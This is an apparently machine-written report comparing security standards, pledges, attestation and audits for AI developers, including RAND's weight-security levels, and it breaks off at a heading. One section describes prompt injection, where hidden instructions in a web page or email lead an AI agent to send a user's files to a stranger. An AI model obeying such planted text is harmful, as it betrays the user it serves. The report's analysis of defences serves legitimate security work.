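# Security standards for AI systems: voluntary pledges, self-attestation and external audit

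## What a security baseline is and who can vouch for it

A security baseline is the minimum set of protections that an industry expects of every company in it. In AI, the idea applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. To support their claims to customers and governments that their systems are secure, some of these companies sign public pledges, some attest that they meet a published standard, and some let an outside auditor inspect their systems. People use these terms loosely, and a buyer who mistakes a pledge for an audit will trust a company more than the evidence justifies.

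Security here means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use, and preventing them from breaking into other people's computers. It is narrower than safety. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is unsafe even if nobody has breached its security.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

The obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, reported that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND counted at least one of the most capable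 models of its time, and arguably two, as having already leaked irreversibly.

Training data, code and know-how also need protection. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a company can lock weights on a few servers, whereas a new training technique is on laptops, in documents and in researchers' heads, and can be revealed in conversation. Other assets include the computing infrastructure, which outsiders may want to use without paying, and the running product with its users' data.

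The attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and warned that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect against the others. The experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference among the major risks. Ordinary users can also attack a model by giving it inputs that make it run code, or by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation.

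An AI system can also cause a breach that no human attacker planned. If it has tools and a network connection, it may reach machines its developer never meant it to touch. Even perfect protection of the model's weights doesn't prevent this, so a company's claim that its systems are secure means little unless it specifies which assets and threats the claim covers.

### The terms

A *control* is one specific protective measure, such as preventing any account that is not on an approved list from copying the weight files. Someone can check whether that measure is in place. It is easy to confuse a control with the outcome it serves, but a company can go years without having its weights stolen just by luck.

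In this report, a *baseline* is a set of controls chosen in advance for a group of organisations. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists this as one of two main meanings. The other is a snapshot of a system's hardware, software and documentation at a given moment, which engineers can compare with the system's later state. An industry can have several baselines at once. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* has three for security, one each for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

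A *standard* is a published document, usually from a standards body, with requirements that someone can check. A *framework* sets out outcomes or practices that each organisation adapts to itself, often with no pass or fail. Both have drawbacks. RAND observed that under flexible frameworks different organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes, while a rigid list can distract a security team from its particular weak spots.

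A *voluntary pledge* is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires. An *attestation* is a statement that specified requirements have been met. The usual vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, warns in its definition that such a statement does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

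That definition doesn't specify who makes the statement. A statement by the company is formally called a declaration; this report calls it *self-attestation*. A statement by an outside body is *certification*, as in Gaia-X's *Certification*, except for accreditation, which vouches for the certifier rather than the company it examined. Marketing departments like the phrase "self-certified", but Electropedia's *first-party attestation* entry deprecates the term "self-certification" because readers may think a certification body was involved.

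In an *external audit*, an independent party with access to non-public information tests a company against stated claims or criteria. The audit may produce a certificate or only a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or organisation whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. A penetration test, in which hired hackers look for a way in, can supply evidence to an audit, but on its own it shows only whether those hackers got in.

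In a study of how nuclear, chemical and health-care firms come to follow security rules, RAND treats requirements, verification and enforcement as separate elements of a working regime. A standard supplies the requirements and an audit supplies the verification, but neither forces anyone to comply. Enforcement has to come from a customer, a regulator or a court.

### First, second and third parties

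The *first party* is the company that provides the system. The *second party* is someone with an interest in using it, usually a customer. A *third party* is independent of both. Any of them can review the same control, but each has a different disadvantage.

Brundage and colleagues argue that a company's statements about itself draw on deep inside access but lack credibility because the company has a stake in the answer. Outsiders, they add, may not have that conflict of interest but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. External audits are meant to combine access with credibility. A large customer may have the leverage to demand documents, but a confidentiality agreement will often prevent it from sharing what it learns with other buyers.

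An auditor must be more than a separate company to count as a third party. The International Organization for Standardization added separate entries for independence and impartiality when it revised its vocabulary (ISO, 2020). The distinction is useful because an auditor can be free of the company's control and still want a particular result, for instance if it hopes for next year's contract.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

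*Assurance* means both justified confidence that a claim is true and the work that produces that confidence. The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, recognises two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000, its general standard for subjects other than past financial accounts.

ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, explains how the two levels differ. At both levels the auditor plans around the same risks and uses the same threshold for what counts as a serious error. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the company's statement is reasonable. For *limited assurance*, the auditor runs fewer tests or takes smaller samples, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially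 wrong. How reassuring that conclusion is depends on how much the auditor tested. Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk that the statement is materially wrong.

The confidence that limited assurance provides also varies widely. ICAEW gives the example of a half-year review of a listed company's accounts, where the auditor mostly asks management questions and compares figures with expectations. That can work because double-entry bookkeeping and last year's full audit support the figures. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has calculated on a spreadsheet, where the same light procedures provide much less confidence. Control over model weights seems closer to the spreadsheet case. There is no double-entry system for file copies, so an auditor who only interviewed managers about them would learn little. Brundage and colleagues match reasonable assurance to the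 second of the four levels on their scale for AI audits.

### One control in five forms

One example of a security control is a rule that only named staff can copy model weights. Several AI companies made a similar pledge in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), where their commitments included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The other wordings below are invented for illustration.

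| Form | How the control appears |
|---|---|
| Pledge | "We will limit access to model weights to those whose job function requires it." |
| Requirement in a standard | "7.2 The organisation shall keep an approved list of staff who may copy model weights, block all other accounts, log every copy, and review the list every 90 days." |
| Signed attestation | "On 1 March the company met requirement 7.2. Signed, Chief Information Security Officer." |
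| Auditor's test | Compare the accounts that can copy weights with the approved list; trace logged copies to people and reasons; attempt a copy from an account that is not on the list. |
| Certificate | "The company conforms to the standard. Scope: model storage and training clusters. Valid for three years." |

With a pledge, a customer knows that the company has promised something in public and would be embarrassed to be caught ignoring it, but not how many people have access, who decides what a job "requires", or whether anything has changed since the signing. The real pledge covers only unreleased weights of models more powerful than anything on the market at the time, and it names no one to check compliance. It also concerns access, which is broader than copying. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not need free access to read its full weights, so a company could let hundreds of engineers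 run a model through a restricted interface while only a handful could copy it.

The standard defines what would count as compliance for the customer. It requires a list, a block, a log and a date for the next review, so two people who looked at the same company should agree on whether it passes. Whether any company does pass is still unknown. A company could also meet the requirement as worded with 900 names on its list.

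An **attestation** is the first form that contains a factual claim about a particular company on a particular date. If the claim is false, someone made a mistake or lied, which is different from falling short of an aspiration. But the customer cannot see what the signatory relied on, which might have been a week of testing or a two-line message from an engineer.

A careful auditor would take the list of accounts from the storage system itself, because a spreadsheet prepared by the company holds only the accounts somebody remembered. The auditor would compare those accounts with the approved list and with the names of people who have left, then check the logs for who copied what, when, and why. Finally, with the company's agreement, the auditor would try to make a copy from an account that should not be able to make one.

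How much the sample shows depends on its size and on how many errors there are. Suppose 200 accounts can copy the weights and 10 of them should not be able to. A random sample of 25 accounts misses all 10 about a quarter of the time. A sample of 60 misses them less than 3% of the time, which is roughly the gain that separates reasonable from limited assurance. But if only one account is wrong, the sample of 60 misses it 70% of the time, and a thief needs only one account. With 200 accounts, it is sensible to check them all. Sampling makes more sense for the logs, which may hold millions of entries, and the same arithmetic applies there.

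After a good audit, the customer knows that an independent party tested the control over a stated period and what that party concluded. But a failed attempt to copy the data shows only that one route is closed, and RAND's list of attacks includes finding another, less secure copy elsewhere. It is also difficult to confirm that the auditor saw everything important, which Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem". The control does not stop a listed employee who takes a bribe, or an intruder who steals that employee's credentials. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

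A customer who sees only a certificate may know less than someone who reads the audit report. The certificate confirms that an outside body was satisfied, and it is short and easy to compare with a competitor's. But it usually leaves out the tests, the sample sizes and the small failures that the certifier let pass. The most important line is the scope, because a certificate for the cloud service that customers log into may not cover the cluster where the company trains its next model.

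### Hard cases

Several AI companies publish safety policies, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework", that commit them to stronger protections as their models become more capable. These policies are best read as pledges, since each company writes its own promises and can rewrite them. RAND found in 2024 that the policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. If a company announces that it has met its policy, that is self-attestation against criteria it chose. An outsider can also audit the company against its policy, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do so, alongside applicable regulations and industry best practice.

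A vendor questionnaire is a long form that a corporate customer sends to a supplier before signing a contract, with questions such as whether the supplier restricts access to model weights and keeps logs. Although the customer asks the questions, as in a second-party review, the answers are the supplier's own word. They remain first-party evidence until the customer checks some of them, by asking for log extracts or visiting. The formal vocabulary does little to clarify this distinction. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, notes that there is no special term for second-party attestation.

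Government laboratories that test models before release are harder still to classify. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by two of them, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers then fixed before release. The laboratories are independent of the developers, so this looks like third-party work, although the government behind a laboratory may also be a customer. Under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, this testing is a model evaluation. It becomes part of an audit only if the testers have deep access to non-public information and use it to check the developer's claims, or its systems and practices, against a standard. A laboratory could spend weeks testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack without checking who can copy the model's weights.

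## What the security standards for AI systems require

An attestation or audit cannot be more demanding than the document it is based on. By December 2026, an AI company could choose among about ten such documents. Some were final and open to certification, but NIST's most detailed work on AI security was still in draft. Some of the documents require a company to run a process for managing risk, while others require it to have a particular protection in place.

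### Standards for a process and standards for a control

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are management-system standards. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in any kind of organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses, including the effects on people. Both are final, and outside bodies certify companies against them.

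ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to decide which parts of its business its information security management system covers, assess the risks there and choose controls to reduce them. An annex lists 93 possible controls, and the company must state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest. It then has to audit itself, report the results to management and fix the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same cycle with its own annex of 38 controls, on subjects such as impact assessments, data quality and information for users.

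A certificate is good evidence that this process exists, but much weaker evidence of any particular protection. Suppose a company lists theft by staff as a risk, accepts that 400 people will have access to the weights, records the decision and reviews it every year. It could well earn a certificate, and a rival that gives access to only 20 people could earn the same one. The annex to ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls on privileged access, staff screening and data leaks, so a good auditor would ask about all three, but the company largely decides how strict each control is.

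A *control standard* requires the protection itself. Under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, a device that guards encryption keys either meets the requirements for its level or fails. According to RAND, standards like this can be concrete because the systems they cover have a lot in common. By contrast, RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This makes them easier to adopt, but buyers can no longer compare companies' claims of compliance.

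### NIST's framework, profile and overlays

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists security among the qualities of a trustworthy system, along with fairness, privacy and others. The framework is final and voluntary. It has no pass mark and NIST issues no certificate for it, so nobody can really disprove a company's claim to "align with" it. NIST has continued to add to the framework for particular sectors. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reported a concept note in April 2026 for a version for operators of critical infrastructure.

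*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) deals only with security. It applies the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as knowing what assets one has, to AI. NIST divides the subject into securing the parts of an AI system, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The profile seems intended more for companies that buy AI than for those that train it. A summary by the law firm Covington, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives customer-service departments and power grids that balance loads as examples of who the part on securing systems is for. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, which comes before the "initial public draft" that NIST planned for 2026.

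The control overlays are the closest thing to a control standard in NIST's work on AI. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, from which it draws its baselines. An *overlay* adapts a baseline to one kind of system by adding controls, dropping others and filling in the details. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines the result as a "fully-specified" set of controls, which is what an auditor would want. NIST plans overlays for five uses:

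- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chat assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which scores or classifies things
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- the developers of AI systems

The developer overlay matters most for frontier companies. NIST (2025) intends to map the catalogue to its existing guidance on secure software development for AI and its draft guidance on misuse of powerful models. The project is also meant to cover particular components, including model weights.

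Little of this exists yet. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), in January 2026. In early December 2026 that outline was still the newest overlay text on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025). The project began as COSAiS, for "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", and became COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Even finished overlays would be optional, since NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

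### The European baseline and the British code behind it

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) comes closest to a general security baseline for AI. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard is final, but like other European standards, it does not bind anyone until a law or contract refers to it.

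Much of the content began in Britain. The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, also with 13 principles. British trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to that code and to earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. The standard's definition of "end-users" still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI (2025) issued a first version as a technical specification in April 2025, and counted 72 "trackable" items under the 13 principles.

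ETSI's provisions address developers, "system operators" who deploy a model, and "data custodians" who control the data. A company that trains a model and runs it for customers is both a developer and an operator. The provisions do not cover researchers whose systems will never be deployed. They span a system's life from design to disposal and use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

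Some of the requirements are easy to check. Developers must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, keep development environments separate, and release cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) so that recipients can tell whether someone has altered a model. Others leave much to judgment. Operators choose controls in light of cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", and using independent security testers is only recommended ("should"). The most specific provision on the theft of weights is one sentence: where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same company complies. For provisions like these, an assessor would rely heavily on TS 104 216, ETSI's companion document on how to assess conformity.

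### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and extends a matrix that many corporate buyers already use to vet cloud providers. It sorts the objectives by who is responsible for them (the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that builds an application, or the customer). This is useful because each of the four tends to assume that another has dealt with the problem. A company can assess itself against the matrix or bring in an outside assessor. The matrix sets objectives and leaves the company to choose how to meet them.

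| Document | Publisher and status | Addressed to | Can compliance be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST; final, version 1.0 (2023) | Anyone who builds or uses AI | No |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST; preliminary draft (December 2025) | Mainly organisations adopting AI | No, it lists outcomes |
| Control overlays (COSAiS, now COSIS) | NIST; one annotated outline (January 2026) | Users and developers of AI | Not yet |
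| EN 304 223 | ETSI; final (December 2025) | Developers, operators, data custodians | Partly, with TS 104 216 |
| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government; final, voluntary (2025) | Largely the same groups | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC; final (2022), certifiable | Any organisation | Yes, as a process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC; final (2023), certifiable | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Yes, as a process |
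| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance; published (2025) | Cloud, model and application providers, customers | Yes, against objectives |
| Security levels SL1 to SL5 | RAND; research report (2024) | Frontier developers | Only roughly |

### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly use RAND's scale to describe how well a frontier developer protects its weights. For its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts from frontier companies, government and the security industry. The report sorts attacking operations into five categories by money, skill and infrastructure. A system reaches a given security level if it can probably stop the matching category.

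To decide which protections belong at which level, RAND asked the experts to score each of its 38 ways of stealing weights. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed against an average technology company. A protection enters at the lowest level where the attack it counters scores above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for every category below states and higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals could skip the defences against them. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, and it adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts.

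| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access control and logs; multifactor login; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logging of all sensitive interactions; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | An interface that makes weights hard to copy; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
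| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data works because a frontier model's weights are huge and its answers are small. If the weights fill two terabytes and the machine can physically send out only one megabyte per second (both figures are invented), copying them would take 23 days of continuous transmission, even for someone with every password. Ordinary text answers would still get through without trouble. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this limit. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. RAND reported overwhelming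 support for confidential computing as the next step. This technique keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, including whether those levels make sense. A few thought the SL3 list was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. Some insisted that weights are not secure unless at most a few dozen people can access them; others called this limit unnecessary or impossible. Experts are therefore much more likely to disagree about what a claim to have reached SL4 means than about a claim to have reached SL2.

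RAND says the lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Each is an estimate of the minimum needed to meet the level's goal. A company could implement every item and still miss the goal, or meet the goal by other means. The levels also cover only the theft or imitation of weights, not sabotage of a model or theft of the training data.

### Work on the upper levels

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and thought that it would probably take help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national programme to get there. Meanwhile, Thiergart, Tzfati and other security engineers published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit body. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and several Anthropic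 staff, but this is not an endorsement by either company.

Version 0.1 of the draft covers the requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It aims to ensure that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so many of its requirements are specific enough to audit. Weights must stay in an "enclave" inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only signed code, and has a physical cap on outgoing data. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw or a back door. Staff are divided into five tiers, with deeper vetting at each, and only those in the top tier may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort.

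Developers would struggle to meet all these requirements today. The cap on data leaving an enclave could rule out training one model across several sites, unless someone carries encrypted disks between them. Thiergart and colleagues also find that current AI chips do not meet the requirements, and that chip-makers' threat models exclude attackers with physical access to the hardware. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft also leaves a gap in assurance, because it takes its building rules from the US intelligence community but has the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, approve the building.

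In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels from weights to research know-how, listing 44 ways to steal it and defining five "insight security levels". RAND presents the new scheme as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", whereas it described its 2024 lists for weights as closer to prescriptive.

### What developers say about their own level

Most published safety policies cover security. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, which evaluates AI models, found measures to protect model weights in 11 companies' policies. It is much harder to find out which security level any of these companies has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this is "not publicly stated anywhere".

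Google DeepMind uses terms closest to RAND's. In 2025 it said it had put SL2 protections in place. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the April 2026 version of its policy raises the requirement for models open to dangerous misuse to "Security Level 2+", meaning SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. iTnews reported that the September 2025 version reserved SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of the company's AI research teams.

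Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows a model to go ahead without the recommended security level if the company judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to models of similar capability. If every developer justified its security by pointing to the others, none would have to improve.

Anthropic uses its own scale. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company hopes and expects to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. By July 2027, it wants to have made a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Its policy is more ambitious for the industry as a whole. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi notes that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4, with protection against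 insiders, including the chief executive.

xAI has claimed that its security would keep critical model information safe from a motivated attacker who is not a state. It has said nothing about future levels, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of developers' safety claims. The same comparison has OpenAI planning to write a stricter security standard at some later date.

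Outsiders' estimates of AI companies' security levels differ. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post on a blog that tracks AI developers, reads OpenAI's plans as "SL2 or slightly better" and finds no details that would make Google DeepMind's plans credible. The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters because RAND left insiders out of SL2 altogether, while calling them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. None of these estimates rests on an inspection, so a customer shouldn't put much weight on them.

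### A thieving insider and a hijacked agent

Two threats show how differently the documents work. In the first, an engineer with legitimate access copies the weights and sells them. In the second, called *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent reads and follows them, perhaps sending its user's files to a stranger.

To guard against insiders such as engineers, RAND's SL3 calls for giving fewer people access, having the rest work through an interface that resists copying, and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive operations. Thiergart and colleagues go further, adding interviews with referees, close monitoring and two people present in the most sensitive rooms. ETSI's EN 304 223 doesn't mention insiders. It requires developers to limit access and protect the weights in proportion to the risk, which might lead to the same controls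 or to much weaker ones. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the same latitude, although its annex covers staff screening and privileged access. Banks and armies have used versions of all these measures for decades, and the dispute is about how much inconvenience is justified.

Insiders can also do damage without copying any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, in 2026, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Nobody took any weights, so a control that only stops copying would not have prevented this.

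The documents offer much less against prompt injection. RAND counts it only where the hidden text makes a computer run code that helps a thief reach the weights. ETSI names indirect prompt injection as a risk in its introduction but not in any provision. A general duty to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks still applies. A more useful rule limits an AI system's access to other systems to what it needs for its function, and requires someone to assess the risk of that access. An auditor can test whether a system has more access than it needs. For example, an agent that summarises email needs to read the inbox but not to send messages, so it fails the test if it can send them.

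The SL5 draft requires a company to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until software and a human reviewer have screened it. This might work for training data, but it is hard to see how it would work for an agent that browses the web for a customer. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. NIST plans two overlays for agents but has published neither. ISO/IEC 42001 predates most commercial agents and has no control written for agents that take in outside data.

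A company can comply with every finished document covered here and still run an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email. At present, a standard can at most ensure that the agent has little information to disclose.

### Which of them could serve as a baseline

A baseline has to be final, apply to the whole industry and contain requirements that someone can check. NIST's framework lacks checkable requirements, and its overlays are not final. ISO/IEC 42001 is sensible for a company to have, but it mostly covers governance, so a certificate is weak evidence that the company has secured its model weights. ISO/IEC 27001 is better on security, and many suppliers already have it. To serve as a baseline, it would need a minimum strictness for the controls that matter and a fixed scope that includes the training clusters.

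EN 304 223 is the best candidate for the large majority of companies that build or deploy AI. It is final and written for AI, and many of its provisions are concrete. The AI Controls Matrix could serve the same purpose for companies that sell through the cloud. Neither is enough for frontier developers, because "proportionate protections" could mean almost anything when the attacker might be a crime syndicate or a state. The obvious starting point for them is RAND's SL3, which is the lowest level that deals with insiders and one on which the experts disagreed mainly about details. Someone would have to turn its list of suggestions into numbered requirements, as Thiergart and colleagues have begun to do for SL5.

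### Do standards arrive too late?

The usual objection to these standards is that AI changes faster than committees can write them. NIST's overlays are the best evidence for this. NIST meant to issue the first public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. More than a year later, it had an outline on predictive AI, the oldest and least troublesome of its five subjects, and nothing on agents. The European standard moved faster, but it grew out of guidelines from 2023 and was not due for national adoption until almost three years later.

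ETSI puts high-level requirements in its standard and implementation examples in a separate guide. It requires companies to update their training when serious new threats emerge, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again. NIST builds on a catalogue of controls that organisations already use, so it only has to add what is different for AI. It also works in public, through workshops and a Slack channel, and companies can start using the ideas before a text is final.

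This reply mostly holds up for the thieving engineer. Limiting and logging access to a valuable file is the same job whatever the file contains, so a developer has no excuse for waiting for an AI-specific document before doing it. The reply is weaker for agents. Broad wording such as "withstand adversarial attacks" won't go out of date, but only because it doesn't say how to withstand them. Writing standards faster wouldn't fix that, since nobody yet has a dependable defence to put in one.

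Construction delays SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, as much as drafting does. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, and hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks, which SL5 depends on, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused as much on physical security. If both timetables are right, the models that SL5 is meant to protect will exist for a year or more before anyone can meet its requirements.

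## How a voluntary pledge is supposed to raise security

A security standard only works if companies adopt it. A government can require them to, but asking them to pledge is quicker. The argument for a pledge is that buyers can't see how secure an AI company is, so they pay too little for security. A public pledge is supposed to make good practice visible and, once enough companies have signed, normal. Customers, insurers and regulators can then punish a company that breaks its pledge, and slower companies have to catch up. Older industries have tried all of this, with mixed results.

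### Buyers cannot see security

Macmillan's *The Lemons Problem and Adverse Selection* explains that what economists call the lemons problem arises when a seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of the goods. George Akerlof formalised it in 1970 with the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. An AI company that spends heavily on guarding its model weights has the same difficulty, because its customers would see the same chat window if it had spent nothing.

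Publishing more helps only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues note that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

Even buyers who can see quality may not pay for it. Forestry certification in the United States puts a uniform label on wood from sustainably managed land. *Making the Brand*, a 2006 law-review note by Archambault, reported that few producers had joined after more than a decade and attributed this to a lack of consumer demand. A company that buys AI has more at stake than a wood buyer because it hands over its own data. But it has much less reason to care about the security of the model's weights, since most of the harm from their theft would fall on the developer and third parties. A promise to protect customers' files will therefore probably win more business than a promise to protect weights.

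### A promise can make companies look alike

The best-studied industry pledge is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how such a programme might work without formal penalties. Members can shame a company that falls behind, even in a closed meeting of chief executives. Managers may come to see the code as part of the job. Companies can also copy practices that work for other members, which they could learn about at the thousands of meetings the association held each year.

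Some of this should carry over to AI. A security engineer who wants a budget can point to a promise the chief executive signed. But the companies that most need to learn may not learn the most. King and Lenox cite Jennifer Nash and J. Howard's study of 16 chemical facilities, in which Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme.

King and Lenox also explain how a pledge could make matters worse. Without a common pledge, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn from the differences. A pledge hides these differences behind what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". After an accident, a careless member can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. This works only while outsiders have trouble measuring what each company does, which is normal in AI security.

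### Someone has to punish a broken promise

On the standard economic view, a company takes a costly measure only if the penalty for skipping it is large enough. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) points out that voluntary environmental programmes make little sense on this view. Anyone who defends a pledge therefore has to explain who will impose a large enough penalty for breaking it.

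Public opinion is one possible reason for companies to keep a voluntary pledge. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, began after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. In industry polls, most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Every company therefore had a reason to want the others to behave, but each had less incentive to behave well itself, because the whole industry would share the blame for any accident it caused.

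Large customers and insurers could distinguish better between companies, because they can refuse a contract or a policy to a single company. For frontier AI, this is still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments build audits into their purchasing rules, require frontier suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, and resolve insurers' requests to exclude such risks from cover.

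The threat of a law may be the strongest incentive. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models an industry whose customers could campaign for regulation but would find it costly. Firms can prevent the campaign by voluntarily restraining themselves. The restraint is real, but a company has no reason to do more than is needed to avoid the law, and less reason to do even that once the threat fades.

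A US scheme for direct selling asks companies to withdraw misleading claims about what their salespeople earn and what their products do, and refers those that refuse to an existing regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). ASAE's *How We're Elevating Trust Through Industry Self-Regulation at BBB National Programs* (2025) credits the scheme with removing more than 7,000 earnings claims and 2,500 product claims in five years, with 29 referrals. These figures warrant some caution because they come from an employee of the organisation that runs the scheme. Misleading sales claims are also easier to detect than security breaches at an AI company, because the claims are made in public and nobody outside the company can watch its staff copy a file.

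### A model of the decision

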